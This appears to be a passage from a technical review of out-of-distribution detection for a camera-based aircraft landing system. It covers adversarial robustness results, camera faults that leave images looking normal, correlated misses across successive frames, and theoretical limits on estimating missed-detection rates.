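| ATD | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| HALO | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

HALO recovers much of the loss, but it does worse than outlier exposure on unaltered images, with an average FPR95 of 36% compared with 14%. When the attack alters the OOD images, HALO's average rises to 55% and outlier exposure's to 100%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues do not state which FPR95 convention they use, but under either one, 55% would be unacceptable on an approach.

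Robust training also reduces accuracy on the main task, so an aircraft's network would be less accurate on every landing, whether or not it was attacked. HALO's network correctly classifies 84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 48% under attack. Among the ImageNet networks of Krumpl and colleagues, those trained against attacks had accuracies of roughly 55% to 74%, compared with 76% for the original.

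Robustness to attack depends heavily on the data. With CIFAR-100 as ID, HALO's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.52, barely better than chance, when the attack altered the OOD images, and no method exceeded 0.5 when it altered both ID and OOD images. With German traffic signs as ID and surface textures as OOD, HALO scored 0.998 without an attack and 0.983 with altered OOD images. This is encouraging for a runway network, which also has a narrow task, but textures are a far shift from traffic signs. An assessor cannot infer from this result how well HALO would withstand attacks on a near shift, such as unfamiliar runway markings.

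ROSS, the method of Stoica and colleagues, needs no retraining. It adds random noise to an image 25 times and takes the median of the resulting scores. More noise makes the detector more robust and less sensitive, as these AUROCs for CIFAR-10 show:

| Noise level | No attack | OOD altered by up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.85 | 0.54 |
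| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

ROSS also gives a bonus to images whose score stays stable under the noise, but only if their median score ranks them as more familiar than the least familiar 5% of ordinary images. The bonus never moves an image across this cutoff or reorders the images on the less familiar side of it, so ROSS accepts the same images as the plain median at any false alarm rate of 5% or less. The bonus can therefore improve the AUROC without changing m at any threshold an aircraft might use.

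### Lower bounds from attacks and upper bounds from proofs

Testing with a particular attack A gives a rate m_A(ε), the share of OOD inputs that the attack gets past the detector. Another alteration might have worked where A failed, so m_A(ε) is a lower bound on m*, apart from sampling error. A better attack can raise the measured rate without any change to the detector.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that its industrial inspection detector had an AUROC of 0.977 on one set of product images without an attack, 0.762 under a standard attack, and 0.671 under an attack tailored to every component of the detector. Both attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255. On a second set, the tailored attack was slightly weaker than the standard one, so a tester cannot tell in advance which attack will come closest to the worst case.

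Differences between attacks also make published results hard to compare. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.96 for its detector without an attack and 0.95 under a standard attack, which looks far better than HALO. But its attacks come from a general toolbox and seem to target the classifier's answer instead of the detector's score. ATD scored 0.80 in the same test, but between 0.49 and 0.59, depending on its training data, when Lyons Keenan and colleagues altered both kinds of image. The OOD sets differ somewhat, but the gap suggests that Li and colleagues used weaker attacks. They also found that doubling the permitted alteration to 16/255 doubled their detector's FPR95 while the AUROC fell by less than 7%, so a small change in AUROC can accompany a large change at the threshold.

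Tripling the number of search steps changed HALO's average AUROC by less than 0.001, which shows that this kind of search had stopped improving. A different kind might still do better, so running the same attack for longer does not establish the worst case.

An upper bound requires a proof. Suppose an engineer can prove that no alteration of size ε changes the score by more than Lε, where L is a constant of the detector. Any OOD input that scores at least τ + Lε is then safe from every such alteration, and

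m_A(ε) ≤ m*(ε) ≤ P( S(x) < τ + Lε, given that x is OOD of a stated type )

The right-hand side is a certified bound equal to the ordinary missed-detection rate at a higher threshold, so a tester can estimate it without running an attack. In the normal-score example with d = 4 and a 5% false alarm rate, an Lε of 1 would raise the bound from 0.9% to about 9%.

The guarantee holds only up to the stated limit. Taking the median over random noise also has a certificate, but that certificate is useful only if the alteration's total length is not much greater than the noise level. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 1.74, which is 17 times the default noise level in ROSS if both use the same pixel scale. At that ratio the certificate gives no useful bound, and the robustness that Stoica and colleagues measured is purely empirical. A certificate for small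 changes to every pixel also does not cover a sticker that changes a few pixels completely, and the bound applies only to the chosen type of OOD input.

### Deliberate acts and rates per flight hour

The hazard-rate sum needs λ, the frequency of the event, as well as an accurate m*. Past fog is a reasonable guide to future fog because the weather does not respond to the detector, but attackers adapt to it. If someone publishes a working alteration, the frequency of attacks may rise from zero within days. The same alteration may work on every aircraft with the same software, so the failures would not be independent. Fixing one weakness may lead attackers to exploit another, which changes both λ and m.

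Some deliberate acts do have usable rates. Pilots in the United States report thousands of laser strikes a year, and an assessor could treat these much like bird strikes. But laser strikes are crude and common, and most need no knowledge of the aircraft. No comparable record exists for attacks on learned runway detectors, and a record of zero attacks would be little evidence about a capable attacker who has not yet tried.

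Aviation therefore assesses security separately from random failure. The main industry standards are DO-326A and its companion DO-356A, known in Europe as ED-202A and ED-203A. The applicant works out which systems an attacker could reach and what the worst effect on the aircraft would be, using the same severity classes as the safety assessment. The applicant then grades how difficult the attack would be, given the access it requires and the protections in place. More severe effects require stronger protection. The grades are qualitative, and the applicant does not have to estimate a probability of attack per flight hour.

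In such an assessment, a robust OOD detector could count as one protection among several, alongside controls on who can load software or reach the camera's data link, but its m* at 8/255 would be weak evidence. The limit of 8 steps per pixel suits research on changes that people cannot see. An attacker who can rewrite the camera feed has no reason to stay within it and could replace the whole image with a recording of a normal approach. A misleading pattern painted beside a runway requires no access to the aircraft, but it falls outside the standards because they deal with unauthorized electronic interaction, not physical attacks.

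### Natural inputs in the same weak regions

Adversarial results matter to a safety assessment as well as to the security team. An attack finds inputs that the detector already accepts, and some of them may also occur naturally.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, a classifier trained on buses but not trains confidently labels an ordinary photograph of a train as a bus. They suspect that natural and adversarial misses both arise from features that the network weights too heavily and that fade quickly when another image is blended in. Their remedy compares how the test image and an ID image respond to the same blending. It raised the entropy detector's AUROC from 0.899 to 0.906 on unaltered images and from 0.138 to 0.318 on altered OOD images. These results are consistent with a common cause, but the gain on unaltered images is small.

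The worst-case rate m* does not measure how often natural inputs land in these regions. Random sensor noise will rarely line up with the worst direction, for the reason given by the √n calculation. Haze and low sun are a greater concern because they change many pixels together and could line up with a sensitive direction by accident. They also change pixels by far more than 8 steps, so a certificate at 8/255 would not cover them. An assessor can use attacks to find weak regions, but still needs images of haze to estimate m for haze.

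## Sensor faults a detector can see and faults it cannot

A detector that checks the camera's images can flag a camera fault only if the fault leaves a trace in them. Sensor noise, dead pixels and a covered lens do, because they change the image's brightness or texture. But a frozen picture, a shifted mounting, a wrong calibration value or a delay can leave every image looking like an ordinary approach, even though the aircraft is not where the image suggests. Other faults, such as dirt building up on the lens, grow so slowly that no image differs much from the one before.

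*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) classifies sensor failures as covariate shifts and gives pixel traps, shifted pixels and noise as examples. That classification fits a noisy image but not a frozen one, which looks completely normal.

A fault may leave a visible trace in an image that is still too small for a detector to flag. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, studied camera faults for a spacecraft that would move about on a comet. They warn that the software that reconstructs colours can spread a broken pixel's error to its neighbours, and that a pixel stuck at an extreme value can make a navigation algorithm produce a wrong result. But 100 stuck pixels in a 512 by 512 image change its average brightness by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 255, far too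 little for a brightness check like the one in the runway example to detect.

### Why a single image may contain no signal

Let x be an image and y the aircraft's true position when the software uses that image. With a healthy camera, each x belongs to a particular y. A fault can break this link without changing the images themselves, and the consequence for the detector follows in three steps:

1. The score S(x) depends on the image alone.
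2. If the faulty camera delivers the same mix of images as a healthy one, the scores also have the same distribution.
3. The detector therefore flags the faulty camera's images exactly as often as ordinary ones, so

m = P( S(x) < τ ) = 1 − false alarm rate

At a 5% false alarm rate, the missed-detection rate m is 95%, the same as for the blind spots that Jaziri and colleagues found in nearly any single score. But here the limit applies to every score that uses one image at a time, so a better network or more training data would not help.

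Suppose the camera freezes 3 nautical miles from the runway. The frozen picture is a real view from that distance, and the training set contains many like it. The aircraft flies on at 140 knots, or 72 metres a second, and after 10 seconds the vision system places it 720 metres too far from the runway. If the detector accepted the picture the first time, it will accept every repeat, because the same image always gets the same score.

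If a shifted mounting turns the camera 1 degree to the left, the runway appears 1 degree further to the right in the image. Software that relies on the original mounting angle then places the aircraft 97 metres to the left of its true position, about twice the width of a typical runway. A correctly mounted camera 97 metres to the left would take nearly the same picture, so the image is in-distribution if that position lies inside the approach cone. If someone loads the wrong focal length into the software, the image does not change at all.

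| Fault | Error in the calculated position | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen picture | Grows by 72 m every second | Comparison of successive images, or a motion model |
| Delay of 0.8 seconds | 58 m along the flight path | A time check |
| Mounting turned by 1° | 97 m sideways at 3 nautical miles, 32 m at 1 | A second sensor, or a motion model |
| Focal length 2% too long | 111 m in distance at 3 nautical miles, 37 m at 1 | A second sensor, or a motion model |

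The argument holds only while the images look ordinary. If the camera mounting twists far enough to tilt the horizon or push the runway out of the picture, a single-image detector may well flag the image.

### Time checks, motion models and second sensors

NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity had a timing fault on its sixth flight, in May 2021. According to NASA, the image pipeline lost one picture about 54 seconds after take-off and gave all later ones inaccurate time stamps. The pictures were genuine views of the ground, so an OOD detector would have had nothing to flag, but the navigation software used them as if the camera had taken them at other moments. The helicopter began to tilt back and forth, and Fox News, citing its pilot, reported that it rolled and pitched by more than 20 degrees before landing safely.

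A time check directly addresses delays. The robot design in *Zephyron* (2026) attaches an identifier to each image, uses a clock that never runs backwards, and discards any result older than a set limit. *Zephyron* acknowledges that this protection is incomplete, because a time stamp applied when the image reaches the computer's memory does not include any earlier delay.

A stuck camera can pass a timestamp check if it sends an old image with a new timestamp. Comparing successive images would reveal the fault, since two real exposures are almost never identical because of sensor noise. *CODiT* (2022) tests detectors on a camera that repeats one image. Two earlier detectors that process each image separately did poorly on this test, while CODiT's method uses a window of consecutive images.

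A motion model uses the vehicle's speed and controls to predict what the camera should report next. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts the output that each suspected fault would produce and uses the control inputs to tell the faults apart. On a runway approach, this could expose even a constant mounting error. A 1-degree error puts the aircraft's estimated position 97 metres to one side at 3 nautical miles from the runway but only 32 metres at 1 nautical mile, so an aircraft flying straight towards the runway would seem to drift sideways at about 1.3 metres a second. A sufficiently accurate inertial sensor would show no such drift.

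A second sensor can reveal both delays and calibration errors. In an example from *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025), a camera image from a moving car is only 0.2 seconds old but no longer lines up with distance measurements from a laser scanner (LiDAR). *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) compares the same two kinds of sensor to detect miscalibration. Its detector classified 96% of easy cases and 94% of medium and hard ones correctly for errors in the camera's focal length and image centre, although it was trained only on errors in the sensors' relative position and angle. These accuracies do not determine the missed-detection rate m. If half the test cases were faulty, 94% accuracy would be compatible with any m from 0% to 12%.

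The second sensor's faults also have to be independent of the first's. Another camera on the same bracket would shift along with the first. Satellite positioning has faults of its own, but a shifted bracket would not affect it.

### A camera-tamper monitor with a declared scope

A designer can also state in advance which faults a monitor covers. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, did this in July 2026 for a monitor that watches surveillance video. For each frame, the monitor computes the average brightness and a measure of texture, the average difference between neighbouring pixels. It compares both with their averages over the last 12 frames that it judged clean, and it reports a covered lens when three conditions hold together:

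- The texture is below 45% of the reference.
- The average brightness has moved by more than 20 levels but not more than 45.
- The new brightness is between 60 and 120.

A separate rule responds to abrupt scene changes, mainly when brightness jumps by more than 80 levels. Further checks suppress alarms caused by lighting patterns or day–night switching. Frames that trigger an alarm never enter the reference. When Ma and colleagues removed this safeguard in a test, the monitor began treating a lasting cover as normal and stopped raising the alarm.

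The narrow conditions keep false alarms rare. The monitor raised none in 9.09 hours of ordinary video, which puts the rate below 0.33 an hour with 95% confidence. But the conditions also exclude many real covers, such as a black lens cap, which the cover rule doesn't detect because the cap takes the brightness below 60.

In controlled tests with 80 clips per condition, the monitor detected 94% of artificial covers. Ma and colleagues also rotated the picture by 18 degrees and moved it sideways by 12% of its width. The monitor raised an alarm on 3 of the 80 shifted clips, the same number as for unaltered clips, as one would expect if the shift barely changed the monitor's measurements. A simple comparison with a clean reference frame detected 77 of the 80 shifts, but it raised alarms on 31% of unaltered clips and on every clip where only the lighting changed. This comparison would be of little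 use on an approaching aircraft, whose view changes constantly.

Ma and colleagues then tested the monitor on real surveillance video to which the dataset's creators had added 576 synthetic tampering events. Only 9 of the 192 covered-lens events fell inside the declared scope. The monitor detected 6 of those 9 (recall 0.667, 95% interval 0.30 to 0.93). Outside the scope, it detected 6 of 382 events of all kinds (recall 0.016), including 2 of the 183 covered-lens events.

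The figure of 0.667 is weak evidence about covered lenses in general. The sample is tiny, and Ma and colleagues counted an event as in scope if it met the monitor's own alarm conditions at some point in its first 300 frames, which favours a high recall. An assessor would also need to know what proportion of real covers meet those conditions, and in this video fewer than 5% did.

The table gives the missed-detection rate for each fault across all events, in scope or not. The photographs come from two outdoor cameras with real physical tampering, and the test on them used only the cover rule.

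| Fault | Controlled clips | Video with inserted tampering | Photographs of real tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | 6% | 96% | 61–80% |
| Defocus or blur | not tested | 95% | 72–100% |
| Moved or rotated camera | 96% | 97% | over 99% |

The monitor flagged about 4% of clean clips, 4% to 5% of normal video frames and less than 1% of normal photographs. For a covered lens, m ranges from 6% to 96%, although the monitor and the name of the fault are the same. Much of this gap arises because the controlled covers that Ma and colleagues generated changed the brightness by 24 to 40 levels, which kept it within the range that the monitor accepts.

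A learned classifier did better on the camera it was trained on. Ma and colleagues trained the last layer of a small image network on two days of video from one camera. On later days from that camera, it missed 11% of tampered frames at a 5% false alarm rate. On a second camera, no threshold with a false alarm rate below 5% caught any tampering. A missed-detection rate m measured on one camera may therefore be worthless for another.

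### Tests on vehicle cameras

In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for road vehicles to recognise bad weather, blocked lenses and defective image sensors from single images. The best reached 97.2% accuracy, but this figure pools all the faults, so it does not give m for any one of them. The pooled accuracy could be high even if the classifier did poorly on a rare fault. The fault classes also cover only visible problems, so the result does not apply to frozen pictures or delays.

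They also measured how the visible faults affect an object detector. Its mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1, fell from 0.65 with a clear lens to 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a leaf partly covering the lens. Failing to detect the leaf would therefore probably do more harm than failing to detect the broken lens. The samples were small, with 50 to 60 images per condition.

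Some spacecraft work uses a detector built for a single fault. *Onboard-Targeted Segmentation of Straylight in Space Camera Sensors* (Gallon, 2026) presents a network that can run on a spacecraft's computer and marks the parts of an image affected by flare and glare from the Sun. A collection of such detectors could cover many visible faults, but their false alarms would add up, and they would not cover faults that nobody had anticipated.

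### Faults that grow slowly

A monitor that compares each frame with recent ones can miss a fault that develops gradually. If ice on the lens reduces the image texture by 1% per frame, 90% of the texture is gone after 23 seconds at 10 frames a second. But each frame still has about 94% of the average texture of the previous 12, and Ma and colleagues' cover rule raises an alarm only below 45%. Keeping alarmed frames out of the reference does not help, because no frame raises an alarm. The rule would react only if the texture fell by more than about 10% per frame.

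A fixed reference avoids this problem. The brightness and edge limits in the runway example come from the training images and do not change, so heavy ice would eventually push an image outside them. But the limits have to be wide enough to cover many airports and lighting conditions, and the network may start to make errors well before the ice is heavy enough to do that.

Slow calibration drift is harder to notice because the images stay sharp and only the agreement between sensors gets worse. Heat alone may not cause much drift. In initial tests, Wan and colleagues repeatedly heated and cooled automotive cameras and found no significant loss of sharpness or calibration. The tests did not cover a knock to the bracket or a mistake during a repair.

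Undetected faults can also last for many flights. If a camera mounting shifts once in 10,000 flights, and an inspection finds the shift 100 flights later on average, about one flight in 100 has a shifted camera. The frequency λ in the hazard sum has to include all the affected flights, not just the one on which the fault began.

### A taxonomy and 94 fault routines

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, November 2026) is the current attempt to list camera, LiDAR and radar faults systematically. It sorts them by cause into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and synergistic faults. Synergistic faults are combinations, such as a cracked lens with condensation in the crack. The paper's free toolkit contains 94 routines that insert simulated faults into recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar.

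The toolkit includes faults that leave each image plausible. It simulates a crashed camera driver by repeating the last healthy image, and a delay by delivering each image 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames late, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at 10 images a second. Some faults can grow gradually from mild to extreme over a sequence. The toolkit labels every frame with the fault and its severity, so a tester could measure m separately for each fault.

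Possenti and colleagues also recommend comparing sensors with one another to find calibration faults, which can leave each sensor looking healthy, and checking time stamps and frame order to find software faults. For hardware and environmental faults, they suggest health indicators for each sensor and diagnosis that uses several sensors.

The toolkit does not supply the numbers that a safety assessment needs. Its routines imitate a fault's symptoms in finished images but do not simulate the physics behind them. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, so an m for "severe" dirt does not correspond to any known amount of dirt. The taxonomy describes each fault's cause, symptom and location, but not how often it occurs. Possenti and colleagues did not measure any detection rates, and they advise treating the toolkit's results as evidence of sensitivity,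 not as safety figures.

Combinations of faults are another gap. Each image receives at most one routine, so two faults occur together only where a single routine combines them. The cameras have 38 routines for single faults, which could form 703 pairs, but only three routines that combine faults.

### Misses on successive images

Sensor faults persist, and successive images taken through the same dirty lens tend to get similar scores. The roughly 750 images a camera delivers during an approach therefore don't give the detector 750 independent chances to notice a fault. If it missed each image independently with a probability of 25%, it would miss ten in a row about one time in a million, but similar scores make such a run more likely.

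In an invented example, the detector misses every image in one out of five cases of lens dirt, and in the other cases it misses each image independently with a probability of 6.25%. The average miss rate per image is again 25%, but the chance of missing ten in a row is now 20%, about 200,000 times higher than if all misses were independent. Checking more images hardly reduces the chance of missing all of them, and doesn't reduce it at all if the picture is frozen.

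The same problem arises when a road vehicle's perception system fails to detect objects. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the miss rate were 10% and frames were independent, the chance of 14 misses in a row starting at a given frame would be 10⁻¹⁴. If each miss instead had a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the average miss rate were still 10%, the chance would be 2.5%.

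The length of a gap in detection can matter as much as the average detection rate. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection probability if the gaps were short enough. A runway system could similarly tolerate an isolated bad position estimate, since other software can smooth it out, but smoothing does not remove the consistent error caused by a fault that lasts for the whole approach.

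*The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for automated driving, therefore requires an explicit formula that links the error rate for single frames to the probability of a hazardous sequence. The formula may differ between conditions, because fog and a dirty lens may not produce the same correlation. A simpler option is to assume a lower detection probability for each observation than tests suggest, as *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) does to allow for correlation over time. However, only data from whole sequences can show whether the allowance is large enough.

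Correlation also reduces the value of test data. The earlier runway example required about 30,000 independent cases without a miss to support an m of 10⁻⁴. Forty approaches, each with a different dirty lens, would provide 30,000 images but only 40 independent cases. If the detector caught the dirt on all 40 approaches, the 95% upper limit for m per approach would still be about 7%.

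## Why out-of-distribution inputs form no bounded set

Fog, altered images and stuck cameras each have their own missed-detection rate. An overall rate would have to be an average over some population of OOD inputs, but the definition of OOD does not specify one. It only rules out the training distribution as the source of an input. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, formulate detection as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that an image comes from the training distribution P, and the alternative is that it comes from some other distribution Q. The missed-detection rate m depends on Q, which could be any distribution except P.

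Counting all possible images equally does not help, because nearly all of them are coloured static, with an average brightness between 127 and 128 on the scale from 0 to 255 and far more edges than any real scene. The simple runway monitor would reject practically all of them, so its m would be close to zero regardless of how it handles fog.

### An overall rate is a mixture

If a share w_k of OOD inputs belongs to shift type k, and the shares add up to 1, the overall rate is

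m = Σ w_k · m_k

This is a weighted average, so with free choice of the weights it can take any value between the smallest m_k and the largest.

Suppose two numbers describe each image, its brightness and its amount of edges, each on a ten-step scale, so that every image falls in one of 100 squares. Ordinary images fall equally often in each of 20 squares. The detector accepts a block of 36 squares that contains 19 of these 20, so its false alarm rate is 5%. Of the other 80 squares, it accepts 17 and rejects 63.

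Suppose also that dense fog always lands in the rejected squares, snow lands in rejected and accepted squares equally often, and dusk always lands in the 17 accepted squares. The detector's m is then 0% for fog, 50% for snow and 100% for dusk.

| Share of fog | Share of snow | Share of dusk | Overall m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| One third | One third | One third | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 85% |

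Equal weights depend on how the tester draws up the list of types. If the tester divides fog into four types by density, the list has six types and the equally weighted m falls from 50% to 25%, even though the detector and the images are the same.

### No upper limit below 100%

An assessor who does not know the weights could still use a value that no m_k exceeds. In the small example, the only such value is 100%, because the rate for dusk is 100%. The same is true of any detector that accepts some region outside the training distribution, because it misses every OOD input of a type whose inputs all fall in that region.

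In the example, the detector could avoid this by accepting only the 19 squares. A real developer, however, knows the region of ordinary images only from samples. The detector has to accept images that are not in the training set, or it would raise an alarm on every landing. The developer therefore has to guess how much an accepted image may differ from the samples.

Jaziri and colleagues found blind spots in nearly any score used alone. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that even exact knowledge of the training distribution P would not remove them. For instance, if P gives several images the same probability, a shifted distribution Q can assign their combined probability to just one of them, and a score based on probability under P will not change.

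### What learning theory rules out

These arguments are about finding a shift that defeats a finished detector, whereas learning theory addresses whether some training method could work for every shift in a permitted set. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as learnable if a method trained only on ID data gets as close as desired to the best available detector as the data grow, at a rate that holds for every permitted pair of ID and OOD distributions.

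Their first impossibility theorem allows any pair of ID and OOD distributions, and detection is then not learnable unless all the available detectors accept exactly the same inputs. This is because the two distributions can overlap. If a slightly hazy view can come from either one, the best decision depends on how often OOD inputs occur, and ID data contain no information about that.

The second theorem rules out overlap, but detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

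- For every input, at least one available detector would reject it.
- There is no limit to how many inputs a detector can accept.
- The family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that it can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions when the inputs are continuous. Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for AUROC.

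They also identify restrictions that make detection learnable again. One is a finite set of possible inputs, with no overlap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, combined with a large enough network. The set of possible digital images is finite, but the number of possible 512 by 512 pixel colour images has about 1.9 million digits. The runway network's 6,410 training images cover almost none of them.

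Another restriction limits how densely inputs can cluster and requires that the family contain a perfect detector. In the small example, if no square could receive more than 2% of the OOD inputs, m could not exceed 17 × 2% = 34%. A third restriction permits only finitely many ID distributions and requires that, for each of them, a single detector come close to the best possible result on the ID data and on every permitted OOD distribution. Checking this requires a list of the permitted OOD distributions, which the assessor does not have.

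Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a no-free-lunch theorem in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They assume that there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that can be divided into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way, and that probability can be spread in any way within the two regions. Under these assumptions, no method can guarantee a chosen accuracy with a training set whose size is fixed in advance. Roughly, any such training set leaves many inputs unseen, and the data don't determine which of them are familiar.

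They also show that ruling out overlap is not enough, even if the developer can collect more data whenever the distribution turns out to be difficult. Their proof uses an interval with a single point missing, because no finite sample reveals which point it is. If OOD inputs make up a share α of all inputs, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α). When α is 1%, this bound is 0.99%, while a system with no detector would have a 1% error rate.

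Garov and Chaudhuri then look for assumptions under which detection works. For each assumption, the last column of the table gives a runway case that would violate it.

| Assumption | Result | Runway case that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs keep at least a known distance τ from all ID inputs | Learnable, and with a training set of fixed size if the ID region has a known maximum width | Haze that thickens gradually from a clear view |
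| No overlap, and either the ID or the OOD density is smooth to a known degree | The same | A frozen picture, which is also a possible ordinary view |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex and has a density | Learnable, but no fixed size is enough | A double exposure, which lies midway between two ordinary images |

In the first case, the detector can simply accept every input within τ of a training image. But the developer has to know τ, which depends on the OOD inputs, and this method can need a great deal of data. Suppose that runway views vary in ten independent ways and τ is a tenth of the range of each. Dividing each range into ten parts gives 10 billion combinations, and the method would need a training image for each.

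Garov and Chaudhuri plausibly suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because real data have favourable properties of this kind. None of the theorems implies that a detector will miss dense fog, but they do imply that a low m for fog guarantees nothing about m for other shifts unless the developer can justify an assumption that connects the shifts.

### A guarantee that depends on the definition of unfamiliar

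OOD detection is closely related to learning a category from positive examples alone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who was willing to discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes but added that "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants". The standard method starts from a list of allowed regions and accepts only the inputs that lie in every allowed region containing the data. It works for every distribution of negative examples if and only if the family of finite intersections of allowed regions has finite VC dimension.

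The runway monitor almost fits this description. The usual ranges of its four image properties form a box in four dimensions. The intersection of two boxes is another box, and boxes have a finite VC dimension. If the familiar images were exactly those inside some unknown box, then by a standard calculation the smallest box around about 4,100 independent training images would, with 95% confidence, have a false alarm rate of at most 1%. This smallest box would also reject every image outside the unknown box, so m would be zero.

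But an image of a runway with a truck on it probably lies inside the box. The guarantee holds only if such an image counts as familiar, so it does not cover the case the assessor is worried about.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) constructs a family of regions for which the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a learner exists that uses no randomness and always outputs a member of the family. The result concerns uncountably infinite sets of inputs, so it does not affect digital images.

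### Why a perfect density model is not enough

A developer with a perfect model of ordinary images could flag those with a low probability density. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this can fail even if the model is exactly right. They assume that the density is above zero for every possible input. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates. If z = f(x) is another way to record the same measurement, with f smooth and invertible, then

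p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose the density of a light sensor's readings is twice as high at 10 as at 100. Recording the logarithm of each reading instead multiplies the density by the reading and a constant, so the density at 100 becomes five times the density at 10. A detector that flags low densities would flag 100 first on the original scale but 10 first on the logarithmic scale, although both scales contain the same information.

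Le Lan and Dinh prove that a change of coordinates can alter the ranking of inputs by density in almost any way. For any continuous score that stays above some positive constant, there are coordinates in which the density equals that score. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of one ordinary input and one anomaly without changing the overall distribution.

They illustrate the problem with an image made almost entirely of near-black pixels, with about one white pixel in 1,000 and one dark grey pixel in 10,000. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as odd, but they have the same density as the black pixels, which are spread over 1,000 times as many shades. The detector would flag only the dark grey pixels, which are hard to see.

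Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath disagree about what this means in practice, because they consider it implausible that a distribution of animal and vehicle photographs would ever produce a house number. If the two distributions don't overlap, a perfect model gives every OOD input a density of zero in any coordinates. They therefore blame detectors' failures on errors in the estimated density. Le Lan and Dinh reply that a little random noise in the images makes every density positive. The dispute matters less for an aircraft, because no developer has a perfect model, and haze and frozen pictures can overlap with ordinary views.

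As a remedy, Le Lan and Dinh describe dividing p by a second density that models the expected anomalies. A change of coordinates affects both densities equally, so the ratio stays the same. But the developer then has to state what anomalies look like, and m is meaningful only for anomalies of that kind.

### Can operational data supply the weights?

Under the theorems, OOD inputs can be almost anything, but in practice some occur much more often than others. Runway images, for example, contain fog far more often than static. A fleet flying given routes over a given period meets a definite mix of conditions, so the weights w_k exist, and an airline could try to measure them. Attackers are an exception, since they can change the mix at will.

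The main difficulty is the types that have not yet appeared. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Their estimate is

chance that the next event is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events)

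A type with probability p occurs exactly once in n events with probability n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is also the chance that the type is absent from n − 1 events and then occurs in the next one. Summing over all types shows that the estimate equals, on average, the chance that the next event after n − 1 events is of a new type.

Suppose reviewers study 10,000 approaches and find 400 with OOD conditions. Most involve fog, low sun or a dirty lens, but 12 types of condition occur only once. The chance that the next approach has a new type of OOD condition is then about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. The ordinary approaches count in the denominator but not in the numerator. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses the same method to count only new items of interest.

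This estimate is useful but has a large margin of error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at no more than 0.6179/n. With 10,000 approaches, the typical error could be as large as 0.8 percentage points, more than six times the estimate itself. The error is smaller when most events belong to common types.

More data may not solve the problem for very rare types. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can estimate the unseen share to within a small percentage of its true value for every distribution. In their proof, two distributions produce the same sample although their unseen shares differ by a factor of 1.4. The Good–Turing estimate achieves this accuracy for heavy-tailed distributions, in which many rare types together have a substantial probability, but the unseen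 share of these distributions shrinks slowly. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of the unknown hazards may then cost too much.

The estimate also depends on how the reviewers define a type. It rises to 4% if they describe the 400 events in enough detail to make each one unique, and probably falls to zero if they use only the labels "weather", "equipment" and "scenery", because then no type is likely to occur just once. The estimate also assumes that events are independent and that their mix stays the same, but approaches on the same foggy morning are related, and new airline routes can change the mix.

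### Frequencies without missed-detection rates

Someone also has to notice an OOD event before it can count. If the reviewers look only at approaches on which the detector raised an alarm, they will never count a type of event that it always misses.

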